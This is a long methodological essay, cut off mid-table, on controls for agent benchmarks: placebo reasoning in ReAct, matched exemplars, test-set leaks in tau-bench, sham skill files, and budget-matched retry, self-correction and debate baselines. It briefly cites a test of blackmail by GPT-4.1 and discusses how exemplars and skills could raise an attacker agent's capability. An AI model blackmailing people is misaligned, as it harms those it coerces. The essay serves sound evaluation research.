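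This fall could mean that the real thoughts helped Opus, or that the empty phrase hurt it, like the gardening passage in the sham notebook. The phrase probably did harm, because Opus won 32 games in the condition with two failed commands, almost as many as with ReAct, and the exemplar in the prompt that Verma and colleagues print for that condition contains no thoughts. This evidence is imperfect because seeing failed commands may itself help an agent, and the study has no plain no-thought condition like the original Act.

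GPT-4 won 30 games with the same prompt and 14 with ReAct, which suggests that the thoughts hurt its performance. Verma and colleagues give one possible reason, which is that models often followed a thought with an invalid command. GPT-3.5 Instruct did so 40% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 80%. The models may have had more trouble with the format than with the household tasks.

The baseline scores support the same conclusion. In 2022, Yao and colleagues tried ReAct on an early version of GPT-3.5 that they called GPT-3, and it succeeded in 78.4% of the 134 games. GPT-4 should not score only about a third as high, as it did for Verma and colleagues. Claude models scored zero with the original prompt until Verma and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time, and the same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1%. Because the scores were so sensitive to the prompt format, the test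 needed a positive control. Comparing ReAct with Act on the new models would have shown whether there was still a benefit to explain.

The table also offers weak evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. When Verma and colleagues removed the names of objects and places from the thoughts at the start of the exemplar, all four models scored 3 to 11 points lower, though each of these drops could be due to chance.

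### Exemplars of the wrong type

When both exemplars came from another task type, every model's score fell below 7%. No other change had such a large effect on all four models. Including one exemplar of every type left scores about where they were, presumably because the matching one was still in the prompt. Verma and colleagues write that replacing just one of the two exemplars significantly reduced performance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Opus did slightly better.

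The synonym test needs more caution because its prompt was faulty. The researchers replaced 36 names in the exemplars, so that a cabinet became a cupboard and a fridge a refrigerator, while the game kept the old names. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 27.6% to 1.6%. However, the substitution also changed letters inside other words. In the prompt printed in the appendix, the command "open" has become "oballpointpen", apparently because it contains "pen", and an agent that copied this command could not open a fridge. GPT-3.5 Instruct scored slightly higher with the synonyms than without them, so Turbo's drop may be an artifact of the prompt rather than a sign of extreme sensitivity to wording.

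The collapse with two mismatched exemplars has a similar weakness. The prompt did not list the game's commands, so the agent had to learn them from the exemplars. Verma and colleagues matched exemplars to tasks arbitrarily, giving "cool" exemplars for "clean" tasks and "put" exemplars for "heat" tasks. An agent that has only seen objects cooled has to guess the command for cleaning. Khoeurn and colleagues had the same problem when they removed a translator that was also their agent's only source of table names. The same remedy applies here, which is to give the agent a list of commands in every condition and then change the exemplars.

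This objection mostly doesn't apply to two smaller tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct, because the exemplars contained every kind of command the task required. In one, the exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere, and the task was to do this with two objects. Success fell from 52% with matching exemplars to 9%. In the other, the exemplars showed how to heat an object, and the task was only to put one somewhere. Heating an object includes picking it up and placing it, so the exemplars covered the whole task, yet success fell from 18% to 0%. The 134 games average about 22 per type, so the fall to 0% may reflect only four games, but the fall from 52% to 9% is much harder to attribute to chance.

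*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) extended the work to the shopping site and to more models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, and reached the same conclusions.

Earlier research on exemplars makes the pattern less surprising. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that giving classification exemplars random labels barely reduced accuracy. The exemplars helped mainly by showing which labels existed, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. An AlfWorld exemplar with placebo thoughts still shows the layout and the commands. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly et al., 2024) tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which exemplars spell out intermediate reasoning, on block-stacking puzzles. The prompting helped when the exemplars were very specific to the class of problem, and the benefit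 faded on problems larger than those shown. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) likewise describes models that copied the style of such exemplars but still got the plan wrong.

### How matched exemplars flatter an agent

When an evaluator shows the agent two solved "heat" tasks before a "heat" task, a person has already recognised the task's type and found a relevant solution. The score then measures how well the agent adapts a solution it was given. The experiment provides no evidence that the agent would do about as well on a seventh type of task, though a reader who sees "71% on household tasks" will probably assume that it would.

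The table allows a rough estimate of how much the matching was worth. Suppose the evaluator had drawn the two exemplars at random from six equally common types. Both would match the task 1 time in 36, exactly one would match 10 times in 36, and neither would match 25 times in 36. For Claude 3 Opus this gives

(1/36) × 56.6 + (10/36) × 60 + (25/36) × 6.6 ≈ 23%

instead of 56.6%. For GPT-3.5 Instruct the same sum gives about 10% instead of 44.7%. These estimates assume that the arbitrary pairings were typical, and a list of commands would probably raise them.

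A matched exemplar is legitimate when the agent's user could supply one. A repair company whose engineers already sort faults by type can store a solved case for each and let the agent read it. An attacker can do the same if they know that a server has a certain kind of flaw and have a published account of how somebody exploited it elsewhere. For these users, the matched condition is the right estimate of reachable capability. It overstates the danger from an attacker who must first work out what kind of flaw the server has. If the agent could find the right account by itself, the scaffold should include that search so that the test can measure it.

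A controlled comparison would give every condition the same loop and the same list of commands. Conditions with exemplars would all have the same number of them, of similar length.

| Exemplars in the prompt | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| None | Performance from instructions alone |
| Two of the task's own type | Performance once somebody has recognised the problem |
| Two drawn at random for each task | Performance when nobody has sorted the tasks |
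| Two from other types | How far a lesson from one type carries over to another |
| Two of the task's own type, with filler for thoughts | Performance without the reasoning in the exemplars |

All exemplars must come from outside the test set. The random exemplars should be redrawn for each task, since a single lucky pair could otherwise determine the result for the whole benchmark. If the agent scores far higher with matched exemplars than with random ones, the report should name the task types the matched exemplars covered and limit its claim to those.

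### Demonstrations from the test set

τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, for instance by changing a flight booking in a database. Its official code includes a "few-shot" agent, which reads some demonstrations before it starts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran this agent with several models on the airline tasks. After they had spent about $1,000, an automated search of the logs revealed that the demonstration file contained tasks from the test itself. The agent had been reading solutions to some of the questions in its own exam.

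Kapoor and colleagues threw out all the results for that scaffold. They did not measure how much the leak had raised the scores, which would have required a second run with clean demonstrations. The final scores would not have exposed the problem, because an agent can succeed through skill or by using a leaked answer. Before running an evaluation, an evaluator can check each demonstration for exact copies or close paraphrases of the test tasks.

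Exemplars taken from saved logs can also carry test answers into a prompt without the researcher knowing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined 2,334 airline records from the same leaderboard. To score a run, the grading program replays the correct solution in the same simulated database, and in 68% of the records the software had added those steps to the list of the agent's own actions. In 58 of these records, the agent had called no tool, yet the record showed the complete correct solution.

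Liu also found that the gap between scaffolds on the leaderboard was largely an artifact of grading. On the 41 airline tasks that involve the database, a general-purpose agent trailed a scaffold written for τ-bench by 13 points across nine models. But τ-bench grades a run only if the conversation formally ends, and the general agent often stopped without formally ending it. τ-bench had graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's runs but only 51% of the general agent's, and counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded every run by the benchmark's own rule, the general agent rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Much of that rise came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing to it. On tasks that require a change, the general agent still rose from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning.

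### Whether newer models still need exemplars

The models whose performance collapsed with mismatched exemplars date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this on newer models, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They ran three models on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks with each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. "Tool-calling" has no demonstrations, "few-shot" adds them, "act" has the model write its actions as text, and "react" has it write a thought as well. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

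| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Demonstrations did not help any of the three models. Sonnet completed as many tasks with them as without, while Haiku completed two fewer and GPT-4o one fewer. Kapoor and colleagues found a leak in the airline file, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the few-shot results should be read with that leak in mind. A similar leak in the retail file would normally have raised the few-shot scores, so it would not explain the lack of improvement.

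ReAct did worst with every model. When asked for thoughts, the three models solved two, two and four fewer tasks than with act, the reverse of what Yao and colleagues found in 2022. But these differences are small. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the run with Sonnet and tool-calling without changing anything, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Even with the models pooled, the difference between act's 29 successes in 45 runs and ReAct's 21 could be due to chance. The scaffolds also differ in ways unrelated to thoughts or exemplars. For example, tool-calling ends the run if the model writes a malformed call, while ReAct lets the model continue.

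Practice in AlfWorld has moved in the same direction. The ReAct prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) lists the game's commands and still adds examples of similar tasks. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) starts its agent with a short explanation of the think-and-act format, shows the available actions at every turn and includes no worked example. Researchers now begin without exemplars, which suggests that newer models can get by on a list of commands, but we don't know how much a matched exemplar would still add. On a hard task such as a break-in, a good example could still matter a great deal. Neither these studies nor the τ-bench comparison compared matched exemplars with exemplars from other task types, so the weakness Verma and colleagues found remains untested in these newer models.

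## Skill files tested against irrelevant text of equal length

A skill file gives an agent instructions for a whole class of problems, such as diagnosing any web server that has stopped responding, whereas a worked example shows how somebody solved one problem. The file is usually named SKILL.md and may come with scripts, templates or reference notes. The scaffold either pastes the file into the prompt or lists the available skills and lets the agent open one. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills and found that the typical instruction file was roughly 1,200 tokens long.

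A skill file also lengthens the prompt, adds headings and often specifies the answer's format, so some researchers have tested skill files against irrelevant text of the same length.

### Human-written and model-written skills

Li and colleagues assembled 84 tasks from outside contributors, each with a skill and a program that checks the result. They tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from about 24% to about 41%, a gain of 16.2 points. In a third condition, which five of the seven combinations supported, the agent received no skill and had to write its own before starting. These model-written skills lowered the average by 1.3 points. In a later run with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, human-written skills raised the average by 16.6 points.

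The third condition, in which the agent wrote its own procedural text, is a rough control for the presence of advice. The agent gained nothing from this text. But nobody matched its length to that of the skill files, and writing it took some of the agent's effort. The text was also often poor. For example, some agents told themselves to use a certain programming library without saying how. Li and colleagues accept that part of the 16.2 points could come from the longer prompt, and say future work needs a control that uses irrelevant text of the same length.

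Their data provide weak evidence against length as the main cause of the gains. Tasks with skills of standard length gained 21.5 points, while tasks with the most exhaustive documentation gained only 0.7. The evidence is weak because the long and short skills belonged to different tasks.

*SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark's first version, objects that the people who wrote the tasks also wrote the skills. For example, a skill for comparing hedge funds' holdings included a script for the two quarters the task covered. Like the matched exemplars in AlfWorld, such a skill shows what an agent can do once somebody has found the right guidance for it. The 16.2 points probably overstate the benefit to a user who picks a skill from a public library.

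### An office-supply guide as the sham

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) supplies the missing comparison with irrelevant text. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote four skills, on cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and formatting reports, and nobody edited them. Huang ran each of 56 tasks three times on nine model configurations from three companies, and counted a task as passed if at least two of the three answers were right. The models answered in a single reply, without tools.

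For the sham skill files, Huang wrote guides to setting up office supplies. They had the same kind of headings, steps and examples as the real skills, and were within 1% of their length. Huang chose sensible instructions over random strings because random strings might have distracted the models in a way that no real skill would.

The models passed 67.5% of tasks with the real skill, 66.9% with the office-supply guide and 68.3% with neither. The pass rate was 0.6 percentage points higher with the real skill than with the guide, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.4. To get this interval, Huang drew 56 tasks at random from the original 56, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. Huang did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. An average gain of more than about 3.4 points from the skill's content is therefore unlikely on tasks like these, but a gain of 2 points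 is possible.

Many of the tasks had little chance of showing a gain. Without any skill, the models passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time. They passed another 11 less than 30% of the time, perhaps because the statistics were too hard for them with or without advice. That left 17 tasks in the middle. If the skill's content added 10 points on those 17 and nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by

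10 × 17/56 ≈ 3 points,

which is still inside the interval. Huang also looked at the 17 tasks separately. There, the skill scored 2.6 points below no skill, with an interval from −11.1 to 5.2. A gain of 10 points is thus unlikely even on the tasks with the most room for one, but a gain of a few points is not.

The skills had some effect, but an average near zero can hide help on some tasks and harm on others. Compared with the sham, the skills turned 26 failures into passes and 23 passes into failures, though chance accounts for some of both. In one case, the task required filling in missing ages with the median, but the skill's notes recommended copying the previous value. The model followed the notes and failed.

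### The missing positive control

Huang did not include a positive control, such as a skill that an expert had written for these tasks, so the test may have missed even a useful skill.

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used both a sham and a positive control. It tested its own library of 216,938 skills on ordinary programming and data tasks. Each model worked with no skills, with three skills picked by keyword search, or with three irrelevant skills of matched length. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% of 1,979 tasks with no skills, 83% with the retrieved skills and 84% with the irrelevant ones, so most of the loss came from adding text at all. The other three models scored about the same in all three conditions.

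For the positive control, the researchers invented tasks that depended on arbitrary rules, such as a made-up checksum, and wrote the rules only in a skill. The models solved none of these tasks without the skill and 72% to 100% with it. In another test, the answers were details from scientific papers, such as drug doses, that appeared in real skills from the library. Success rose from zero to between 61% and 78% with these skills.

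These results show that the models read skills and apply them when they lack the information, but not that a good skill could have raised scores on the ordinary programming tasks, where the models already passed 87% to 96%. A positive control has to run on the same tasks as the treatment, and its effect should be about as large as the one the evaluator is looking for, since a test that detects a jump from 0% to 98% may still miss a gain of 5 points.

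The same caution applies to security tests. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) analyses 180 runs of an agent in capture-the-flag exercises, where the agent must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string. Skills raised success by 8.9 points (95% interval −6.8 to 24.6). The paper calls this a null result and suggests that skills add little when the system's responses already show the agent what went wrong. That may be right, but the interval also includes the 16.2-point gain from *SkillsBench*, so an evaluator could not use these runs to argue that skills don't help an attacker.

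### A Popperian coding skill

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists should try to refute their theories rather than confirm them. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, by Mehmet İşcan, tests a skill that applies this idea to a model's own code. The model has to state a hypothesis about the program it needs to write, design severe tests of that hypothesis and revise before answering.

İşcan built a series of prompts, each adding one ingredient to the last. The first is the bare task. The second adds Popperian headings with nothing under them, and later prompts add a numbered procedure, then a formula for the severity of a test, and finally the rest of the full skill. The sham was ordinary advice on good coding practice, as long as the full skill but without any Popperian content. İşcan preregistered his hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data.

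Four of the prompts were tested by automatically running the code the models wrote. The strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had one attempt at each of 163 problems. The weak model, a Qwen coding model with 0.5 billion parameters, had eight attempts at each of 164 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, counting a problem as solved for the weak model if at least one of its eight programs was correct.

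| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Qwen 0.5B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Bare task | 95.1 | 34.8 |
| Popperian headings only | 95.7 | 56.7 |
| Full Popperian skill | 95.7 | 56.7 |
| Sham of equal length | 96.9 | 54.3 |

İşcan predicted that the full skill would beat the bare task by at least 5 points on the strong model, Sonnet. No skill could have met this prediction because of a ceiling effect: Sonnet solved 155 of the 163 problems without help, and the remaining eight were worth only 4.9 points. The intervals around the differences between the four prompts all lie within 5 points of zero, which shows that the prompts do about equally well on problems this easy but is not evidence about harder problems.

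The weak model had plenty of room to improve. The full skill raised its score by 22.0 points, but the bare headings raised it by the same amount and the sham by 19.5. The interval for the full skill minus the headings runs from −6.1 to 6.1, and for the full skill minus the sham from −4.3 to 9.2. The procedure under the headings could still add several points, although the best estimate of its effect is zero.

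Achieving a best-of-eight score in practice also requires someone to identify which of the eight programs works. When the weak model chose one itself, its choice was right for 25.6% of problems, about the same as a random pick. An attacker can often identify a working program more easily, by seeing whether an attempted break-in succeeds.

### What it means that the sham worked

The weak model's gain with the sham file was real, because the programs ran and passed their tests. By contrast, a patient who feels better after a sham operation may still have the same heart disease. The result undermines only the explanation that the model needed a Popperian procedure to improve.

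We don't know which shared ingredient produced the gain. General advice on good coding may have helped, in which case the sham was a weaker treatment rather than an inert one. Or the gain may have come from instructions on how to lay out the answer, which the headings-only prompt included and the bare prompt did not. The scoring program failed any answer in which it could not find the required function. If it could not read many of the bare answers, that would help explain why the weak model solved only 5.5% of problems on its first attempt with the bare prompt, compared with 37.2% with the full skill. İşcan could test this by adding the layout instructions to the bare prompt. Comparing first attempts would also help, but he did not collect them for the headings or the sham.

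If an irrelevant skill file of equal length raises a model's score, the bare-prompt baseline may underestimate how dangerous the model is. An evaluator who ran only the bare prompt would have put this model's best-of-eight score at 34.8%, when almost any orderly prompt would have raised it by about 20 points.

### Error reports without the errors

Programmers often show a model its failed code and the resulting error and ask it to try again. A better second attempt may come from the information in the error, or from the extra attempt and the wording of the request. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, July 2026), a preregistered study, separated these explanations using small coding models. Each condition allowed four new programs per case. One prompt described the errors, while a placebo prompt had the same form but no useful information about them.

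Of 40 difficult cases, the models solved 10 with the real error information and 12 with the placebo. İşcan also trained the model on the error information. The trained and untrained models each solved 8 cases, while a model trained on errors matched to the wrong tasks solved 10. These figures come from the tests used for screening, and İşcan had not yet confirmed them on hidden tests.

The samples are small. Treating the two prompt conditions as independent gives a 95% interval of about −25 to 15 percentage points for real minus placebo. İşcan therefore does not claim that error information is useless. The study is more valuable for its decision rule, which requires a treatment to beat the untreated baseline and then its placebo.

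*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, which tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, shows why the second comparison is needed. In one set of tests, its procedure approved all three published skills because they raised the pass rate compared with using no skill. It also approved a placebo for the same reason. Prism, a tool that automates experiments on evaluations, used a placebo in a test of blackmail by GPT-4.1. It replaced prompt text that encouraged independent action with neutral text of similar length.

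A skill's content can still matter. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) tested skills for logic and mathematics problems by changing the name and the body of each skill separately. Rewording the procedure or renaming the skill mostly preserved its effect, but keeping the name and replacing the procedure removed the largest gains. Together with Sha and colleagues' results on made-up rules, this suggests that content matters when it gives the model something it would not have worked out by itself, whereas Sonnet probably did not need a skill to tell it to test its code.

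### How to build a sham from text

The sham should match the skill in everything except the ingredient under test. For a skill on diagnosing servers, the sham should have the same number of tokens, headings, numbered steps and code blocks, and the same tone. If the skill includes a firm instruction to check every log before acting, the sham should include equally firm instructions about an unrelated activity, such as arranging a stockroom. Every arm, including the one with no skill, should include any instructions about answer format. If the skill comes with a script, the sham should come with one that runs but does something irrelevant.

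Matching the length of the skill file and the irrelevant text only helps if the model receives both in full. In İşcan's Popperian study, one way of running the small model cut off prompts after 2,048 tokens without warning, while the full skill took up about 4,900. The test would have compared only fragments of the files, but İşcan noticed the cutoff and ran the model another way.

The sham text must not itself lower the agent's performance. In *EconSkills* (2026), a web agent succeeded in 41.0% of runs with no skill and 49.3% with a suitable one. When the prompt instead contained the raw record of a relevant earlier run, success fell to 7.0%, and the agent typically gave up after about 8 steps instead of 20. An evaluator can detect a harmful sham by comparing it with the arm that has no added text, especially if the comparison includes the length of runs as well as the scores.

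An evaluator can also keep a skill file's content and change its form. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares no skill with five versions of the *SkillsBench* skills, from general principles to detailed checklists. The researchers checked each rewritten version against a list of the original's essential content. Length and formatting still varied, so a difference in performance between versions would not show which aspect of presentation mattered.

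The tasks must leave the bare model room to improve. Trial runs can identify tasks that it solves perhaps 30% to 80% of the time. The evaluator should then run the bare model on those tasks again to get a fresh baseline, so that regression to the mean isn't mistaken for an effect of the skill file. A short expert hint on the same tasks can serve as the positive control.

All arms should run during the same period. In simulations, *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* compared a useless skill with a stored baseline from before the provider had improved the model. Every statistical rule approved the skill at least 65% of the time. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first good one can also lead to approval of useless skills. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every task, approved them in up to 34.5% of the simulations.

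Finally, a program should score the outcome wherever possible. İşcan also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the Popperian prompts' outputs on three separate cases, using a scale from 0 to 20. The average rose from 4.6 for the bare task to 9.1 with headings, 13.2 with the procedure and 14.4 with the full skill. But the judge also gave 10 points to a text that contained the skill's labels about severity but no code and no procedure, against an average of 14 for genuine outputs with the same labels. The rising averages alone therefore don't show that each ingredient helped. The judge was highly consistent when it scored the same work twice, so a reliability check would not have exposed this problem. If a program can't score the outcome, for instance because running the result would be dangerous, the evaluator should also have the judge score some empty texts like this one to measure how many points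 the vocabulary adds.

### When the agent decides whether to use the skill

Many scaffolds let the agent decide whether to open a skill. Comparing runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs in which it didn't is misleading, as in Zhang's example of the useless tool. The bias in that example came from coin tosses, but it can also arise because the agent opens the skill more often on easier tasks.

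Suppose a skill does nothing at all. The agent repairs 90% of 100 easy servers and 30% of 100 hard ones. It opens the skill on 80 of the easy servers, because their faults resemble the skill's description, and on 20 of the hard ones. Success with the skill open is

(80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3)/100 = 78%,

and success with it closed is

(20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.3)/100 = 42%.

The useless skill appears to add 36 points. If the agent opened it mainly when it was stuck, a useful skill could appear harmful.

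Zhang cites a study by Cho and Park in which runs that retrieved a skill succeeded more often than runs that did not. But on the tasks where the agent had retrieved a skill, it did worse than in paired runs with skills switched off. The runs without skills also showed that these tasks differed substantially in difficulty from the tasks where the agent had not retrieved a skill. Even the paired comparison does not cleanly estimate the skill's effect, because it still selects tasks by whether the agent retrieved a skill during a run.

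The evaluator can avoid this by randomly choosing which runs have access to the skill, then comparing all runs with access, including those in which the agent ignored the file, to all runs without access. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark whose design is public, will assign agents no skill, a hand-picked skill or a library of skills to choose from.

This comparison measures the effect of access to a skill. Suppose access raises success from 60% to 64%, and the agent opens the skill in 40% of runs. If an unopened skill has no effect, the whole gain comes from the runs where the agent opened it, and the average effect in those runs is 4/0.4 = 10 percentage points. Zhang notes that this assumption can fail, because the names and descriptions of skills are in the prompt and may change the agent's behaviour even if it never opens one.

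Another solution is to use a sham file, which has the same name and description as the real one but contains irrelevant text. The evaluator randomly assigns each run to the real file or the sham. The two arms are identical until the agent first opens the file, so the agent opens it for the same reasons in both. The runs in which it did so are therefore comparable, and the difference in their success rates estimates what the real text adds over the sham. The evaluator has to count all of these runs, even those in which the agent closed the file as soon as it saw that the text was irrelevant.

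## Repeated attempts and bigger budgets as the comparison

The weak coding model in İşcan's Popperian study solved 5.5% of its problems in one attempt and 34.8% in eight, with the same bare prompt. Many scaffolds also call a model several times per task, to plan, criticise, vote or retry, so the extra calls may account for part of any gain. A budget-matched baseline can show how much of the gain comes from those calls.

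### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5.5% and k = 8, the formula gives 36%, close to what İşcan observed. With a 1% success rate per attempt, an agent would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

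The formula, like İşcan's best-of-eight scores, describes a usable result only if something can recognise a correct attempt. Otherwise the agent has to submit one at random, and its success rate stays at p however many attempts it makes. Voting can help without a checker, but only when right answers are common enough. On yes-or-no questions, a majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time if the model's accuracy on each answer is 60%, but only 32% of the time if it is 40%.

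The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard, so it overstates the benefit of retries when tasks differ in difficulty. With the full Popperian skill, İşcan's model solved 37.2% of problems on the first attempt. The formula predicts that eight attempts would solve 98%, but they solved 56.7%. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) ran a plain web agent three times on 187 shopping tasks. The agent succeeded in 47.8% of runs, so the formula predicts at least one success on 86% of tasks, but the actual figure was 54.0%. It succeeded all three times on 42.3% of tasks, where the formula predicts 11%. The agent could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so a retry helped only with the few in between. Evaluators therefore have to run the retry baseline rather than calculate it from a single average.

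### Retries against three coding agents

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three well-known agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with example tests that the agent may run, and separate tests decide the score. When a program fails, LDB debugs it, LATS searches through alternative versions, and Reflexion writes a note on what went wrong before trying again.

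The researchers compared these agents with simple baselines that did no such analysis. "Retry" prompted GPT-4 for a new program whenever the last one failed an example test, up to five attempts in all. "Warming" did the same but gradually raised the temperature so that later attempts would differ more. "Escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs. Every agent except escalation used GPT-4 throughout.

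| Agent | Problems solved (%) | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0 | $134.50 |
| LDB | 93.3 | $6.36 |

Warming did as well as LDB at less than half the cost. Reflexion and LATS scored slightly below a single GPT-4 attempt, though LATS cost about 70 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still an open question whether reflection and debugging help models write code, but accepted that they might help on harder problems. HumanEval was poorly suited to detecting such a benefit, because GPT-4 failed only about 17 problems without a scaffold.

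Newer models may have seen HumanEval's problems in training, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4 from June 2023. It solved 86.5% of the problems in one attempt, 90.6% with warming and 80.2% with Reflexion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, still credits Reflexion's self-critique with raising the score from 67% to 91%. A different version of GPT-4 or a better prompt could account for most of that gap, since the later baseline of 86.5% was already close to 91%.

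On harder problems, accuracy can keep rising over many more retries. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% with one attempt to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. It could submit ten final answers per problem. An evaluator who gave such a system one attempt would conclude it had almost no ability.

### Self-correction with and without the answer key

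In a self-correction scaffold, the model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Earlier studies reported large gains from this, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the gains with that stopping rule and then removed the rule. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with up to two rounds of correction.

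| Model and questions | One answer | Correction, stopping when right | Correction, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

With the answer key, the model never revises a right answer, so its score cannot fall. Even random guessing would raise the score a lot. The common-sense questions have five options, so someone who learns that an answer is wrong can pick one of the other four at random and, if that is wrong too, one of the remaining three. This finds the right answer half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as self-correction did, and GPT-4 to 91%, higher than self-correction did.

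Huang and colleagues also found a case where the first prompt was worse than the correction prompt. On a constrained writing task, seven calls with self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With clearer instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. The same bias arises when developers tune their own scaffold and neglect the baseline.

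These models date from 2023, and newer ones may judge their own work better, but the problem with the answer key doesn't depend on the model. If a scaffold gets feedback from the test on whether it has succeeded, its score is valid only if the real user would get the same feedback. An attacker often would, but retries may still be less useful outside the test because a failed break-in can alert the defenders.

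### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The original study compared three debating copies with a majority vote over three answers. But each copy answers again in every round, so two rounds of debate produce nine answers, including the initial three. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,319 school mathematics problems, giving debate and majority voting equal numbers of answers.

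| Answers per problem | Majority vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate did better than a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time. It also did slightly better than a vote among three answers, but when debate and voting each used nine answers, debate scored 5.2 points lower, a larger gap than chance would explain.

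Equal numbers of answers do not mean equal numbers of tokens, because debaters also have to read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the difference. If K copies answer in each of T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, and read only the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. Here r is the model's own writing as a share of all the tokens in one independent answer, including the prompt. With three copies, three rounds and r = ½, the debate costs as much as 9 + 6 = 15 independent answers. The nine-answer vote thus won on a smaller budget.

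That makes the result stronger, and the same logic applies generally. If a baseline does at least as well as the scaffold while using no more budget, the scaffold's design has brought no gain over what that budget could achieve without it. To show a gain, the scaffold has to beat a baseline that uses at least as much budget, because a win over one that uses less could come from the extra budget alone.

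Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to nine published studies. A system of several agents had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the baseline combined several independent answers. Only about 15 of those 53 original leads were larger than chance would explain. He chose the studies himself, and six of the nine were sceptical re-examinations, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

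One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, is especially clear because the vote used the debaters' own first answers, given before the debate. Averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%. But in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

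Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also built a sham debate, in which each agent read messages about a different question. On 250 exam questions, a small Llama model scored 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with the irrelevant ones. The difference is too small to show that the content of the messages mattered.

### Web agents with five extra steps

Hajimiri and colleagues applied the same kind of control to agents that use websites. They tested three modules that learn from earlier tasks during the evaluation. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes general instructions based on successful runs. Agent Skill Induction (ASI) turns successful runs into small Python functions that the agent can call. ReasoningBank stores lessons from both successes and failures. All three use tokens to produce this material, which the agent then has to read at each step.

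Agents with a module could take up to 10 steps per task. The plain agent, which had no module, could take up to 15, and a simple program removed duplicated text from the pages it read. The researchers ran every combination three times on 655 tasks from WebArena, which simulates a shop, a discussion forum, a shop's administration panel and a site for software projects. The table gives the success rate, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

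| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
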